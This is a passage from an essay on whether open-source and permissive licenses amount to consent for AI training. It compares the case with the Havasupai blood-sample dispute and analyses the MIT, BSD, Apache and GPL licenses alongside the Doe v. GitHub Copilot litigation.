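The best-known dispute over reused samples involves the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon. The facts here come mainly from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which, as is usual at that stage of a case, viewed them in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out, and she prepared a grant application for schizophrenia research almost immediately.

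Researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people between 1990 and 1992. They soon concluded that diabetes was growing too fast in the tribe for genes to explain it, but researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, though the Havasupai believe that their people originated in the canyon. In March 2003 a tribal member, Carletta Tilousi, went to a graduate student's dissertation defense, asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, and got an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

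According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, the donors had signed a form that allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but they believed that the research was only about diabetes. Markow has said that she had permission for wider genetic studies, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). The form's wording could cover schizophrenia, which is a disorder, but it is much harder to see how it covered migration.

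No court decided who was right about consent. The 2008 appeal was about whether the plaintiffs had given proper notice of their claims. On 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members, according to Mello and Wolf (2010) in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*. It also agreed to return the blood, provide scholarships and help build a clinic, without acknowledging liability. Mello and Wolf say the settlement leaves open what counts as adequate consent to later, unrelated studies, but Caplan and Moreno (2010), in *The Havasu 'Baaja tribe and informed consent*, take it to mean that people can be wronged when researchers don't fully and precisely inform them of how their DNA might be used. A settlement can't establish that as law. But the regents spoke of wanting to "remedy the wrong that was done", which suggests that they didn't think the signed form settled the moral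 question.

Like the Havasupai donors, the developer agreed to broad wording that she understood more narrowly. The differences between the cases mostly weaken the developer's complaint. By the court's account, Markow planned the schizophrenia work around the time that the researchers were asking for blood for a diabetes project, so she could have told the donors. In 2012, nobody could have told the developer about a code assistant, because none was planned. The researchers also presented the project to the Havasupai in person, from a script, so both sides had more than the form to rely on. A closer match for the Havasupai case would be a company that invites people to share code for one purpose while already planning to train on it.

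The remedies don't transfer well either. The university could return the vials. In another case that the law professor Hank Greely recounts in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, Texas had to incinerate about 5 million newborn blood spots that it had stored and let researchers use without the parents' consent. A company can delete its copies of a library, but that doesn't change the model it has already trained on them.

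Caplan and Moreno's own answer was to stop treating donors as research subjects and ask them to make a gift to science, giving up all control over how researchers use it. A permissive license looks a lot like such a gift, and their proposal is probably the best support that bioethics offers for treating the license as consent to training. But they wanted researchers to ask for the gift openly, and the gift was to scientific research. They did not suggest that old samples had been gifts all along.

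### Scope, temporality and the autonomy trap

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) apply this tradition to AI. Both work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They argue that people can consent to the initial use of their data for training but can't meaningfully consent to everything it may lead to, a difference they call the "consent gap". They focus on personal data such as faces, voices and health records, and they note that consent in data protection may differ from authorization in copyright. So each of their three problems needs checking against licensed works.

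The scope problem is that companies scrape data without telling people, and that even people who know can't foresee what a model will produce. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who records audiobook narration and could end up with a synthetic voice making political endorsements. The lack of notice is a weaker complaint for the developer, since the MIT License lets people use her code without notifying her. Her complaint about unforeseeable output is also weaker, since open licenses would be nearly useless if they covered only the results their authors foresaw. The argument is much stronger when the output might imitate a particular person, such as an illustrator with a recognizable style.

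The temporality problem is that people consent to training once, but the consequences continue. Developers can't easily remove one person's data from a trained model, they go on modifying the model, and its output may become training data for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent decay" in which each step moves further from what the person agreed to. This conflicts with EU data protection law, which lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data. Open licenses are different because users rely on them to last. But consent decay still applies to them, since by 2026 a licensor's file may have passed through models from several companies, most of which never looked at her license.

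In the autonomy trap, consenting reduces a person's later freedom. For example, someone agrees to share financial records, and a lending model trained on them later restricts that person's access to credit. The nearest equivalent for licensed works is economic. A programmer who shares code freely may help to train a system that lowers the price of her own work. Pistilli and Trevelin don't develop this version, but it seems to me to be the part of their argument that fits contributors best. However, the model would have been just as good without her code. Refusing would not have protected her, so it is hard to say that her own consent trapped her.

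### Whether code needs the same protection as blood

One objection is that research ethics protects bodies and privacy, and a spreadsheet library involves neither. The developer also published the file so that strangers would use it. Bioethicists themselves don't apply one standard everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for robust consent grows with an intervention's risk, its impact, how controversial it is and how private the part of the body is. A nurse with a long line of patients, for example, doesn't have to explain the tiny risks of a clean needle to each one. By that reasoning, a short license file might be enough for code.

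The Havasupai case is a partial answer, because much of the harm there came after the blood was drawn and wasn't bodily. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that researchers should take group, cultural and dignitary harms into account as legitimate risks. Programmers who feel used have a much milder complaint than a tribe whose blood was used as evidence against its origin story, but the complaints are similar in kind. According to the Stanford entry, the need for consent also grows when the person who wants to act has a conflict of interest and when nobody is supervising, and both factors count against AI companies.

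Even when the standard for consent is lower, as with a routine blood test, it is usually still wrong to force a patient who refuses or to exploit a patient's ignorance. So the objection seems right about how much explanation most code calls for. A single sentence about training would probably have been enough for the spreadsheet library. The objection is less convincing for other material under the same kinds of terms, such as a forum post about an illness or a photograph of the photographer's children.

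### Consent as a waiver

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), reject the idea that consent is mainly about autonomy. In their view, as a review titled *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008) explains, doctors seek consent because they are asking a patient to waive a particular obligation, such as the obligation not to cut people. Heart surgery involves waiving more than a pulse check does, so it calls for a higher standard. Manson and O'Neill also worry that rules for reusing data and samples are becoming unworkable, because researchers would have to go back to the original subjects for every new project.

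This account focuses on which norms the developer waived, and here it is more useful than a list of conditions. The MIT License waives copyright's rules against copying, changing and selling her code, provided that the notice stays. If the rule against copying was the only norm that training would otherwise have broken, she waived it, even if she had never heard of code models. If training also broke some other norm, perhaps one against using people's gifts to undercut them, she didn't waive that norm, because the license doesn't mention it. And if no norm forbids learning from published code, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation in effect argues, there was nothing to waive. People who disagree about whether she consented may therefore be disagreeing about which norms apply to training.

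The waiver account works best where everyone already agrees on the norm being waived, as with surgery. There was no such agreement about AI training in 2012, so it is unclear what a waiver would have covered. The reviewer complains that the book has almost no case studies, which leaves readers guessing about how to apply it. Critics also argue that if consent existed only to prevent deceit and abuse, it would be hard to explain why an honest doctor must go over a serious risk again when a patient has misunderstood it. And people need to know roughly what they are waiving, which brings back some of the questions about understanding that the account was meant to avoid.

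### Collective rules and fair return

Others conclude that individual consent is the wrong way to govern AI training. One programmer's refusal doesn't change a model trained on millions of repositories, and the consent of some programmers doesn't protect those who refused, or who never published anything, from losing clients to the model. Asking more often doesn't help much, since people who face constant requests tend to click through them. Pistilli and Trevelin make a version of this argument and say the burden should shift from individuals to the companies that build and deploy AI.

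There are precedents for acting without individual consent. Governments change traffic rules, which affect accident rates on a large scale, without asking each citizen. For studies of anonymized health records, the Stanford entry suggests that individual consent may protect patients poorly because few of them can assess data security. It suggests that legal and technical safeguards, along with democratic decisions on any remaining risk, would work better. Competition law can also apply where consent is not meaningful. In 2019 the German competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making users accept data collection from other services to use the site. Facebook appealed the decision.

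Indigenous nations offer the clearest model of collective control. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* reports on 42 interviews with tribal leaders, researchers, review board members and others about how tribes oversee genetic research on their citizens, including through formal agreements with institutions. This oversight has to continue after the first approval, because a group's permission can be stretched to new uses just as an individual's can. According to Caplan and Moreno, the Havasupai's council and the university's review board had both approved the diabetes project, but that did not stop the later studies.

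Open-source programmers have no council, and although some projects have foundations, nobody can speak for everyone who has released code under an open-source license. Many programmers would resent anyone who tried. Fair return avoids some of that difficulty, because a company could pay into a fund for maintaining widely used software without finding out who agreed to what. Individual payments are less promising, since one person's contribution to a large model is nearly impossible to isolate. But paying programmers who object to code models on principle does not mean they have consented.

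The Common Rule contains a compromise that might work for AI training. A review board can waive consent for people who were never asked, but not for the samples of anyone who was asked for broad consent and refused. Under a similar rule for training, a public body could approve the use of old licensed works without contacting every author or claiming that a developer in 2012 had consented, but companies would have to leave out the work of anyone who had said no.

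## Permissive software licenses

Developers who want to give code away usually copy a standard license into the repository and fill in the year and a name. The best-known permissive licenses are the MIT License, the BSD licenses, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, and version 2.0 of the Apache License, which the Apache Software Foundation published in January 2004. All three let anyone reuse the code for free, even in products they sell. Differences in their wording that hardly mattered before AI training may matter now.

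### The three grants, clause by clause

The MIT License permits "any person obtaining a copy" of the software, including companies, competitors and people the author would dislike, to "deal in the Software without restriction". It lists using, copying, modifying, merging, publishing, distributing, sublicensing and selling as examples. Training isn't on the list, but the words "including without limitation" come before it, so an unlisted act can still be permitted. Anyone who trains a model on the code certainly copies it and, in an ordinary sense, uses it. The strongest support for the narrow reading, that the author permitted only the use of a working program, is that "the Software" means the program and its documentation.

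The MIT License's one condition is that the copyright notice and the permission notice go into "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Most programmers think this applies only when they distribute code, but the text has no such limit, so read literally it covers a company's private copies too. Many repositories keep the notice in a single file in the top folder, so if a training team splits these repositories into separate source files, most of the files lose the notice before a model produces anything. A judge might well treat the missing notices as a technicality.

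The BSD licenses permit "redistribution and use in source and binary forms, with or without modification". They don't include the phrase "without restriction" or an open-ended list of rights, so the case for training has to rest on the word "use". On the other hand, the conditions apply only to redistribution. Anyone who redistributes source code must keep the notice in it, and compiled programs must come with the notice in their documentation or other accompanying materials. A company that trains on BSD code in private therefore has no condition to meet until it gives somebody the code. The three-clause version also forbids using the contributors' names to endorse or promote derived products without written permission.

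Under Apache 2.0, each contributor grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright license to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works, display and perform it, sublicense it and distribute it. These permissions closely follow the rights that US law reserves to copyright owners. If training infringes copyright because it copies or adapts the code, Apache 2.0 seems to permit that copying or adapting. Anyone who distributes the work or a derivative must include the license, mark changed files and keep the existing notices.

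The Apache License defines object form to include anything that results from "mechanical transformation or translation" of source form. The drafters presumably had compilers in mind, but a lawyer for an AI company could try to describe a model's weights as object form. The argument would probably backfire, because the company would be conceding that its model is a form of the code it was trained on, and anyone who distributes object form must give recipients a copy of the license.

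| | MIT | BSD | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts permitted | Dealing in the software "without restriction" | Use and redistribution, with or without changes | Copying, adapting, displaying, performing, sublicensing and distributing, plus a patent license |
| When the notice is due | In all copies or substantial portions | On redistribution | On distribution of the work or a derivative |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Perpetual and irrevocable |

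If a developer chose a permissive license in 2012, a company could reasonably cite its broad wording as evidence that she permitted training, most easily under MIT or Apache, since she added no limit of her own. But the company can't infer her intentions from the wording, because thousands of people with different intentions used the same text. As for whether her consent was valid, she chose the license freely, but nobody had explained model training to her. Apache's grant is also "irrevocable", whereas research ethics lets a volunteer leave a study at any time.

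### Freedom of purpose

The strongest reason to count these licenses as consent is that an open-source license may not restrict the fields in which a program is used. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, approves licenses that meet its Open Source Definition. Under the sixth criterion, a license may not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Another criterion bars discrimination against persons or groups. The organization has approved the MIT, Apache 2.0, and two-clause and three-clause BSD licenses.

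Permissive licenses don't mention AI, but open-source programmers had already argued about whether authors should control the purposes their code is used for, and the Open Source Definition excluded licenses with such controls. Developers who disagreed could write their own terms. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, released code under the MIT text with an added line requiring people to use the software for good and not evil. The Open Source Initiative has not approved that license, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, treats it as non-free. A developer who used the MIT text unchanged therefore chose a license that gave them no say over what the code was used for.

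If that choice was deliberate, an author's surprise at a later use is a weak objection. The rule exists for uses an author would not have foreseen or liked, since nobody needs a promise of freedom for uses that everyone welcomes. The rule also fits Alexander's version of the mental account, in which consenting means giving up a complaint, here about the purposes for which other people use the software.

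Lawyers have drawn a similar conclusion about copyright. According to Skadden's *Ruling on Motion To Dismiss Sheds Light on Intellectual Property Issues* (2023), a law firm's memo on the Copilot case, open-source licenses generally don't restrict how people use the code, so the programmers could not argue that using it as training data was infringement, though owners of proprietary works still could. No court had held this when Skadden wrote the memo, but the lawyers who sued over Copilot based their case on other claims, which lends the view some support.

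The freedom-of-purpose argument is weakened because the Open Source Definition sets rules for licenses, and authors can use those licenses without holding any view about the definition. Many people chose MIT because it came first in a menu or because a library they admired used it. The MIT License is also about a decade older than the definition, so the definition can't show what the license's drafters meant. And a geneticist who uses a program presumably runs it, so that example doesn't resolve the doubt about "the Software". The argument is therefore convincing for a veteran of the open-source debates but weak for a student who uploaded coursework. Surveys of developers give some idea of how many people resemble each.

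### The request for credit

The best argument on the other side relies on the same sentence of the MIT License, which grants permission "without restriction" but "subject to the following conditions". The condition is to include the notice. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, describes attribution as one of the most common conditions in open-source licenses. Someone who gives permission on a condition has agreed to the act only if the condition is met. If a woman lends her neighbor a ladder on the condition that he return it by dark, she hasn't agreed to an overnight loan, even if she didn't mind what he used it for.

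A code model normally supplies a function without naming its author. Its weights don't record which files a suggestion came from, so in most cases the model couldn't credit anyone even if a user asked. The author offered the code to everybody and asked only for a notice giving credit, but the model's users get the code without that notice. *Class Action Against GitHub Copilot* (Waters, 2022) quotes a critic who objects that Microsoft has no right to treat open-source code "as if it were in the public domain". That is a fair description of using permissively licensed code without its notice, because the notice is nearly all that separates MIT code from code that nobody owns, apart from the disclaimer of liability.

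The notice also helps users learn the terms and find the author. US law protects such notices under Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the law's original purpose as adapting copyright to the internet by making sure that users knew the terms on which they had a work. Someone who finds a date-parsing function in a repository can see who wrote it, that it is free to use and that the author accepts no liability, but someone who gets the same function from a coding assistant sees none of this. The author in turn loses a visitor who might have reported a bug or offered a job, and such visitors are what people who publish code partly to become known hope to get in return.

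The MIT license requires its notice to be included in copies and substantial portions of the software. Learning from MIT code and then writing something new has never required a notice, so output that matches no particular file probably doesn't either. The plaintiffs in the Copilot case cited GitHub's internal research as showing that Copilot reproduced training code about 1% of the time. If that is right, about 99% of suggestions would not have needed a notice, but a million suggestions would still contain around 10,000 reproductions. Some of those would be too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect.

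The attribution condition in permissive licenses is strong evidence that authors did not consent to uncredited copies, but much weaker evidence that they did not consent to training. A company can also address much of the complaint about uncredited copies without changing the training data. GitHub has added an option to Copilot that blocks suggestions matching public code, and a feature that shows where matching code appears and under what license. An author who objects to training itself needs another reason, for example that credit was the reason for sharing the code and authors get none when a model learns from it. Some authors surely feel that way, but a company could not have learned this from the standard licenses, which never required credit for learning from the code.

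### A license in place of an answer

Some dataset makers treat a permissive license as a reason not to ask the author anything. *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example because its makers had to write down their reasoning. It presents six benchmarks that test how well models handle whole software projects. Most of its makers work at JetBrains, which sells programming tools. They collected 4,343 GitHub repositories under the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD license, each with at least 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) and ten contributors.

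The researchers published their benchmarks with datasheets, which are standard questionnaires about how a dataset was made. For one dataset, which pairs bug reports with the code changes that fixed them, they answered the question about whether the people involved had consented by saying that they "did not ask for consent directly" but had collected only permissively licensed data, "ensuring that it can be reused". They had not notified anyone or sought an ethical review, but they explained how people could request removal.

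Long Code Arena's answer is candid, but it responds to a question about consent with a fact about reuse rights. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the question was probably about autonomous consent, and the answer offers institutional consent. Filtering by license still has merits as a working rule. Anyone can check a license file, software can check millions of them, and the filter excludes everyone who gave no license or a stricter one. Long Code Arena was also built to test models rather than train them, so the people concerned had less to object to. The researchers expected at most a limited impact, which seems reasonable.

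The rule is weaker given whose work the dataset contains. To build the bug dataset, the researchers downloaded more than 8 million issues (bug reports and requests), 7 million proposed code changes and 34.4 million comments. Many issues come from users who never chose a license for anything. The MIT License covers software and its documentation files, and a complaint that the program crashes on Windows is hard to describe as either. Even for the code, one license file covers the work of ten or more contributors, most of whom accepted a license that someone else had chosen.

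Asking for consent would sometimes have been possible. The researchers picked out 50 bug reports by hand in each of three programming languages, and a small team could write to the people behind those 150 reports in a few days. Nobody could do the same for a training set of millions of files, so the effort of asking better explains the reliance on licenses there than it does for the bug reports. BigCode, which built a large open dataset of code for training, combined a license filter with an opt-out.

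Long Code Arena's licenses are better evidence of consent than most because the paper includes only repositories with a commit after 1 June 2023, almost two years after GitHub previewed Copilot. The maintainers were still working on these projects when code models were well known, and the permissive licenses were still in place. This is some sign of acceptance, and a stronger one than a repository abandoned in 2012 can provide, though leaving a license unchanged may involve little deliberation.

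### *Doe v. GitHub*: the claims

The programmers who sued over Copilot allege that its makers did not filter the training code by license. Miller's opinion quotes their allegation that the training data included code from "all available public GitHub repositories". Two anonymous programmers filed the first suit in November 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in California, hoping to represent everyone in their position. Two more filed Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) on 10 November, and the cases were combined.

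On the case website, GitHub Copilot Litigation, the plaintiffs' lawyers based their argument on 11 popular open-source licenses that all require attribution, including MIT, Apache and the GPL. The complaint accuses Copilot's makers of "software piracy on an unprecedented scale" and of stripping authors' names, copyright notices and license terms from their code. It also alleges that Copilot's goal was to replace much of open source with a paid service under GitHub's control, an objection that concerns Copilot's purpose and has little to do with notices. According to the law firm Jones Day (2023), the complaints allege that the tools' suggestions often reproduce code from public GitHub repositories almost exactly.

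The plaintiffs did not sue for copyright infringement, the obvious claim when someone copies code. According to Skadden, this was because the licenses already allowed the use. They probably also wanted to keep the companies from arguing fair use. The programmers instead relied mainly on breach of contract and Section 1202, which forbids people to remove or alter copyright management information, such as the author's name and the license terms, when they know or should know that this will help someone infringe.

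Judge Jon Tigar issued the first ruling on 11 May 2023. He dismissed several claims, including fraud, negligence, unfair competition and breach of GitHub's terms of service (McCarthy 2023, *How Can AI Models Legally Obtain Training Data?*). The Section 1202 claims about removing notices survived, as did the claim that the companies had broken the open-source licenses. But the programmers could not yet seek money for past harm, because they had not shown Copilot reproducing their own code. They could seek only an order to prevent future copying, and the 1% figure was part of the basis for allowing that.

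To look for their code in Copilot's output, three of the programmers prompted it with material such as the opening lines of their own files and put the results in a new complaint. One of them was Doe 1, whose code was under the MIT License. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), dated 3 January, Tigar accepted that these three could now seek damages. But the examples were modified versions of their code, including one with a few cosmetic differences in wording, and Tigar held that Section 1202 applies only to identical copies, so their claim under that section failed.

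The same order contains the closest thing in the case to a ruling on training. The programmers claimed that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by training on the code without following its licenses. Tigar dismissed the claim because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect equivalent rights, and this one was in substance about unauthorized reproduction. On that view, a developer who gave code away and objects to a use they never agreed to has to sue for copyright infringement, which these plaintiffs had not done. Another judge might draw the line differently, and Tigar's earlier order had been more favorable to claims about use.

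### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Tigar dismissed the Section 1202 claims for good in June 2024. On 27 September, he certified the order for appeal, which allowed the Ninth Circuit to review it before the rest of the case ended (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The question on appeal was whether Section 1202 requires identical copies, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal. Three judges heard argument on 11 February 2026 and ruled for the companies on 16 September.

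Miller accepted that the programmers could sue, since they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but rejected their claim because, on their own account, Copilot generates new code that never had a notice in it. Miller wrote that someone who makes a new work and leaves out the information "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*). Similarly, typing out a chapter of a library book from memory without mentioning the author may well infringe copyright, but it doesn't remove the author's name, as tearing out the title page would.

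This test differs slightly from Tigar's because it depends on removal, not on whether two pieces of code match exactly. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting the companies, notes in its commentary *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), which also filed a brief, had warned that the programmers' reading would create a freestanding right of attribution. On the day of the ruling, Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026) called it a big win for internet users and programmers.

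The programmers' lawyers also argued, too late, that the companies were liable for removing notices from real copies of the code while preparing it for training. This "input" theory fits Miller's test much better, since the copies existed and had notices in them. But the panel treated the theory as forfeited and did not consider it because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not sufficiently put the court on notice that they wanted to pursue it. The judges wrote that the "complaint is not about training", although the lawyers had begun the lawsuit by contending that training itself violated programmers' rights. A better-drafted complaint could raise the point again.

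The appeal did not cover two contract claims, one for violating the open-source licenses and one for selling the licensed code. Duane O'Brien, the executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols two days after the ruling that the license claim was still before the district court. O'Brien added that anyone who builds on open-source work, including AI companies, should keep the required notices. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, called the decision very easy to overread and noted that the judges left open whether generating the code infringes copyright.

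No judge in the case has decided whether "without restriction" covers training, whether the companies needed a license to train, or whether anyone consented. A ruling on the remaining license claim may not settle these questions. Doe 1 argues that Copilot should have followed the MIT License, which treats the license as a valid permission with a condition attached. If Doe 1 wins, the companies broke the condition, but Doe 1 may still have permitted training with credit. If Doe 1 loses, it could be because the suggestions were too short to need a notice. The plaintiffs have not had to tell the court whether they would have agreed to training if Copilot had credited them, and their answer would be better evidence about consent than a verdict on either contract claim.

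## Copyleft and share-alike licenses

The MIT License requires little besides a notice. Authors who choose copyleft also require anyone who builds on their work and passes it on to give everyone else the same freedoms. If the 2012 developer had put her spreadsheet library under the GPL, a company could still have sold it, changed it and run it on its own servers. But if the company distributed a changed version, it would have had to license that version to everyone under the GPL and supply the source code.

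AI companies have trained on a lot of copyleft material without offering similar terms in return. In *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) found that InCoder was the only popular code model of the time whose makers had tried to exclude copyleft code. Even they used Stack Overflow answers, which are under share-alike licenses. Whether any of this broke a license depends on what happens when the company copies the work, produces a model, and offers it to others, and when the model produces output.

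### The clauses

The 1991 GNU General Public License, reproduced in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, requires anyone who distributes or publishes a work that "in whole or in part contains or is derived from the Program" to license the whole work to everybody, free of charge, under the GPL (section 2(b)). Section 3 also requires them to supply the source code, defined as the preferred form of the work for making modifications. Under section 5, nobody has to accept the GPL, but copyright law forbids modifying or distributing the program without permission, and nothing else grants that permission.

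Under section 0 of the GNU General Public License, version 2, "Activities other than copying, distribution and modification are not covered by this License". The next sentence leaves running the program unrestricted, so the drafters were probably reassuring users that the license would not interfere with ordinary use. Section 0 is therefore a poor source of consent to anything else, because an author who leaves an act outside the license has neither permitted nor refused it there. Training a model involves copying the file, which the license covers, and then calculating new weights from the copy, which is arguably not copying, distribution or modification.

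Version 3 of the GNU General Public License mostly replaces "distribute" with "convey", which means enabling other people to make or receive copies. According to the license text on Hackage, a software archive, interacting with a user over a network without transferring a copy is not conveying.

Share-alike licenses work in much the same way. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) examines version 4.0 of CC BY-SA, the license on Wikipedia's text. Anyone who shares "adapted material" must put it under the same license or an equivalent one. Adapted material is anything derived from the original and modified "in a manner requiring permission" from the copyright holder. Whoever receives it also automatically gets an offer of a license from the original author. But under section 2(a)(2), which covers copyright exceptions, "where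 Exceptions and Limitations apply to Your use, this Public License does not apply".

### Copying the work for training

Szkalej and Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, did their study independently with funding from the think tank Open Future. They divide the making of a model into five stages: collecting the data, converting it, labelling it, training, and the finished model. They conclude that the stages before the finished model normally involve copying that needs a license or an exception, because EU law counts even temporary copies in a computer's memory as reproductions.

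The EU's data-mining exceptions probably allow training without a license. If they do, CC BY-SA imposes no share-alike duty on a company that trains on a Wikipedia article, unless the rights holder has reserved the right to mine it. American fair use would have the same effect, and the problem of pirated copies in *Bartz* wouldn't arise for GPL libraries, because anyone can lawfully download them.

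Even if no exception applies and the company needs the license, copying the library onto its own servers doesn't trigger the GPL's copyleft duty, which begins only when somebody distributes or publishes the work. Version 3 explicitly lets people make and run covered works without conditions as long as they don't convey them.

Szkalej and Senftleben think that share-alike terms still apply to CC BY-SA articles when someone publishes a training set that includes them. A publisher could argue that cleaning and reformatting the articles are only "technical modifications", which never produce adapted material under the license. Szkalej and Senftleben reply that the license would still forbid adding restrictions to the articles themselves. They also suggest that a publisher who removes the terms may leave later model developers without the lawful access to the articles that the EU exceptions for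 text and data mining require. Lawyers still disagree about what lawful access means, but this is one of the few ways share-alike might affect training directly.

### Whether a model is an adaptation

Szkalej and Senftleben argue that a trained model usually isn't adapted material, so the link with the share-alike obligation "is broken". The finished model works without its training data, and they describe it as a giant collection of data points and vectors. Unless the model still contains a protected part of the original work, nobody needs the author's permission to share it.

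A June 2024 paper, written when there was almost no case law, treats memorization as a possible basis for enforcing share-alike, but one too uncertain to rely on routinely. European courts have set a low threshold for copying. Two seconds of a sound recording may be enough, as may eleven words of text if they reflect the author's creative choices. Without seeing the training data, an author would struggle to prove that a model's weights contain such a fragment, though a judge might require the developer to prove that they don't.

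By contrast, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an article on copyright in the generative-AI supply chain, holds that a model is most likely a derivative work of its training data. If so, a model that copies from Creative Commons material without crediting it falls outside the license. Al-Kaswan and Izadi likewise say that language models can be seen as derivatives, in which case publishing one under different terms would be a clear license violation.

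Memorization has since become a stronger argument. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorized song lyrics reproduced by a model are infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats it as well established among AI scientists that if someone can extract a text from a model, the weights encode it in some form. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes a deliberately extreme example. A programmer trained a small model, with five million weights, to memorize and print the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, which is under GPL version 2, and released the weights under the MIT License to ask whether that could be allowed.

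Model weights that are in effect a compressed copy of the Linux kernel are probably an adaptation of it. But a general model's training probably left nothing that anyone could extract from the developer's spreadsheet library. A single model could therefore be an adaptation of the kernel, which thousands of repositories copy, and not of the library. If so, copyleft would bind models mainly on behalf of the most famous works, and most contributors would get nothing from it.

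As of 2026 no court had decided whether weights trained on copyleft data are a derivative work, according to inno3, a French open-source consultancy. Al-Kaswan and Izadi point out that many licenses have irreconcilable conditions, so a model that counts as a derivative of all its training data might have to carry several incompatible licenses at once. AI developers can present this as a reason to reject the derivative-work view. But the GPL's drafters had already addressed such conflicts in section 7 of version 2, under which someone who cannot satisfy both the GPL and another obligation may not distribute the program at all.

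### Selling access and publishing weights

Even if a model were a work based on a GPL library, its owner would have no copyleft obligations until it distributed the model. People who use ChatGPT or Copilot exchange text with a company's servers, and the model's weights stay on those servers. Under version 3 of the GPL, interacting with users over a network without transferring a copy does not count as conveying the work. Version 2 has no such provision, but its copyleft condition applies only to works that are distributed or published, and most lawyers would probably read it the same way.

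A company that lets people download its model weights is distributing them. The condition would therefore apply to developers who already share their models but not to those who keep them private, which is nearly the opposite of copyleft's purpose.

Free-software programmers knew about this gap before 2012. Version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), from 2007, requires people who modify a program and let others use it over a network to offer those users the source code. A contributor to the forum thread *Welcome diverse approaches to training data* cites it as proof that copyleft can adapt to new technology. The AGPL would help the developer only if a model counted as a modified version of her library, which is the same question as before. She could have chosen the AGPL and didn't, which is some evidence that she accepted companies running her code as a service. The evidence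 is modest, because she would have had in mind a company hosting a spreadsheet tool rather than training a model.

### What the model produces

Under section 0 of GPL version 2, the license covers a program's output only if the contents are themselves a work based on the program. The drafters were thinking of people running the licensed program, as when a compiler inserts pieces of itself into the software it builds. Training a model doesn't involve running the licensed code, but it seems sensible to judge the model's output the same way, by what it contains and not by how it was produced.

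Szkalej and Senftleben think share-alike conditions don't apply to most AI output, because it takes only ideas, concepts or styles from the training data, and copyright doesn't protect those. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* is less favorable to developers. It treats generated works as derivatives unless they are near-duplicates of a training example or too different from it to infringe. In the United States, Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub* called Copilot's output new works, but only in rejecting a claim about removed notices.

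Szkalej and Senftleben think the share-alike condition applies when output contains protected parts of a CC BY-SA work, and that the person sharing the output has to comply. Not knowing where the text came from is usually no defense. They suggest that the AI company might be responsible too, by analogy with European rulings against The Pirate Bay and against a seller of media players whose add-ons linked to illegal streams. Exceptions for quotation and parody could still excuse particular uses.

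A copyleft condition is most likely to be broken when someone uses a model's output, and that person may not know they are breaking it. For example, a programmer might accept forty lines from a coding assistant and put them in a proprietary product. If those lines come from a GPL library, the programmer has done what the license was written to prevent, with no notice to warn them. The library's developer didn't consent to copying on those terms but, as with missing MIT notices, this is little evidence of whether they consented to the training.

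### Consent given for a return

Al-Kaswan and Izadi also argue on moral grounds that some developers believe in free software strongly enough to add a legal text to their work to keep it free, and that commercial use without credit "is not what they had in mind". In other words, a copyleft author agrees to reuse on the understanding that others will share what they build from the work. If a company keeps what it builds to itself, the author's consent no longer holds, because it depended on that understanding.

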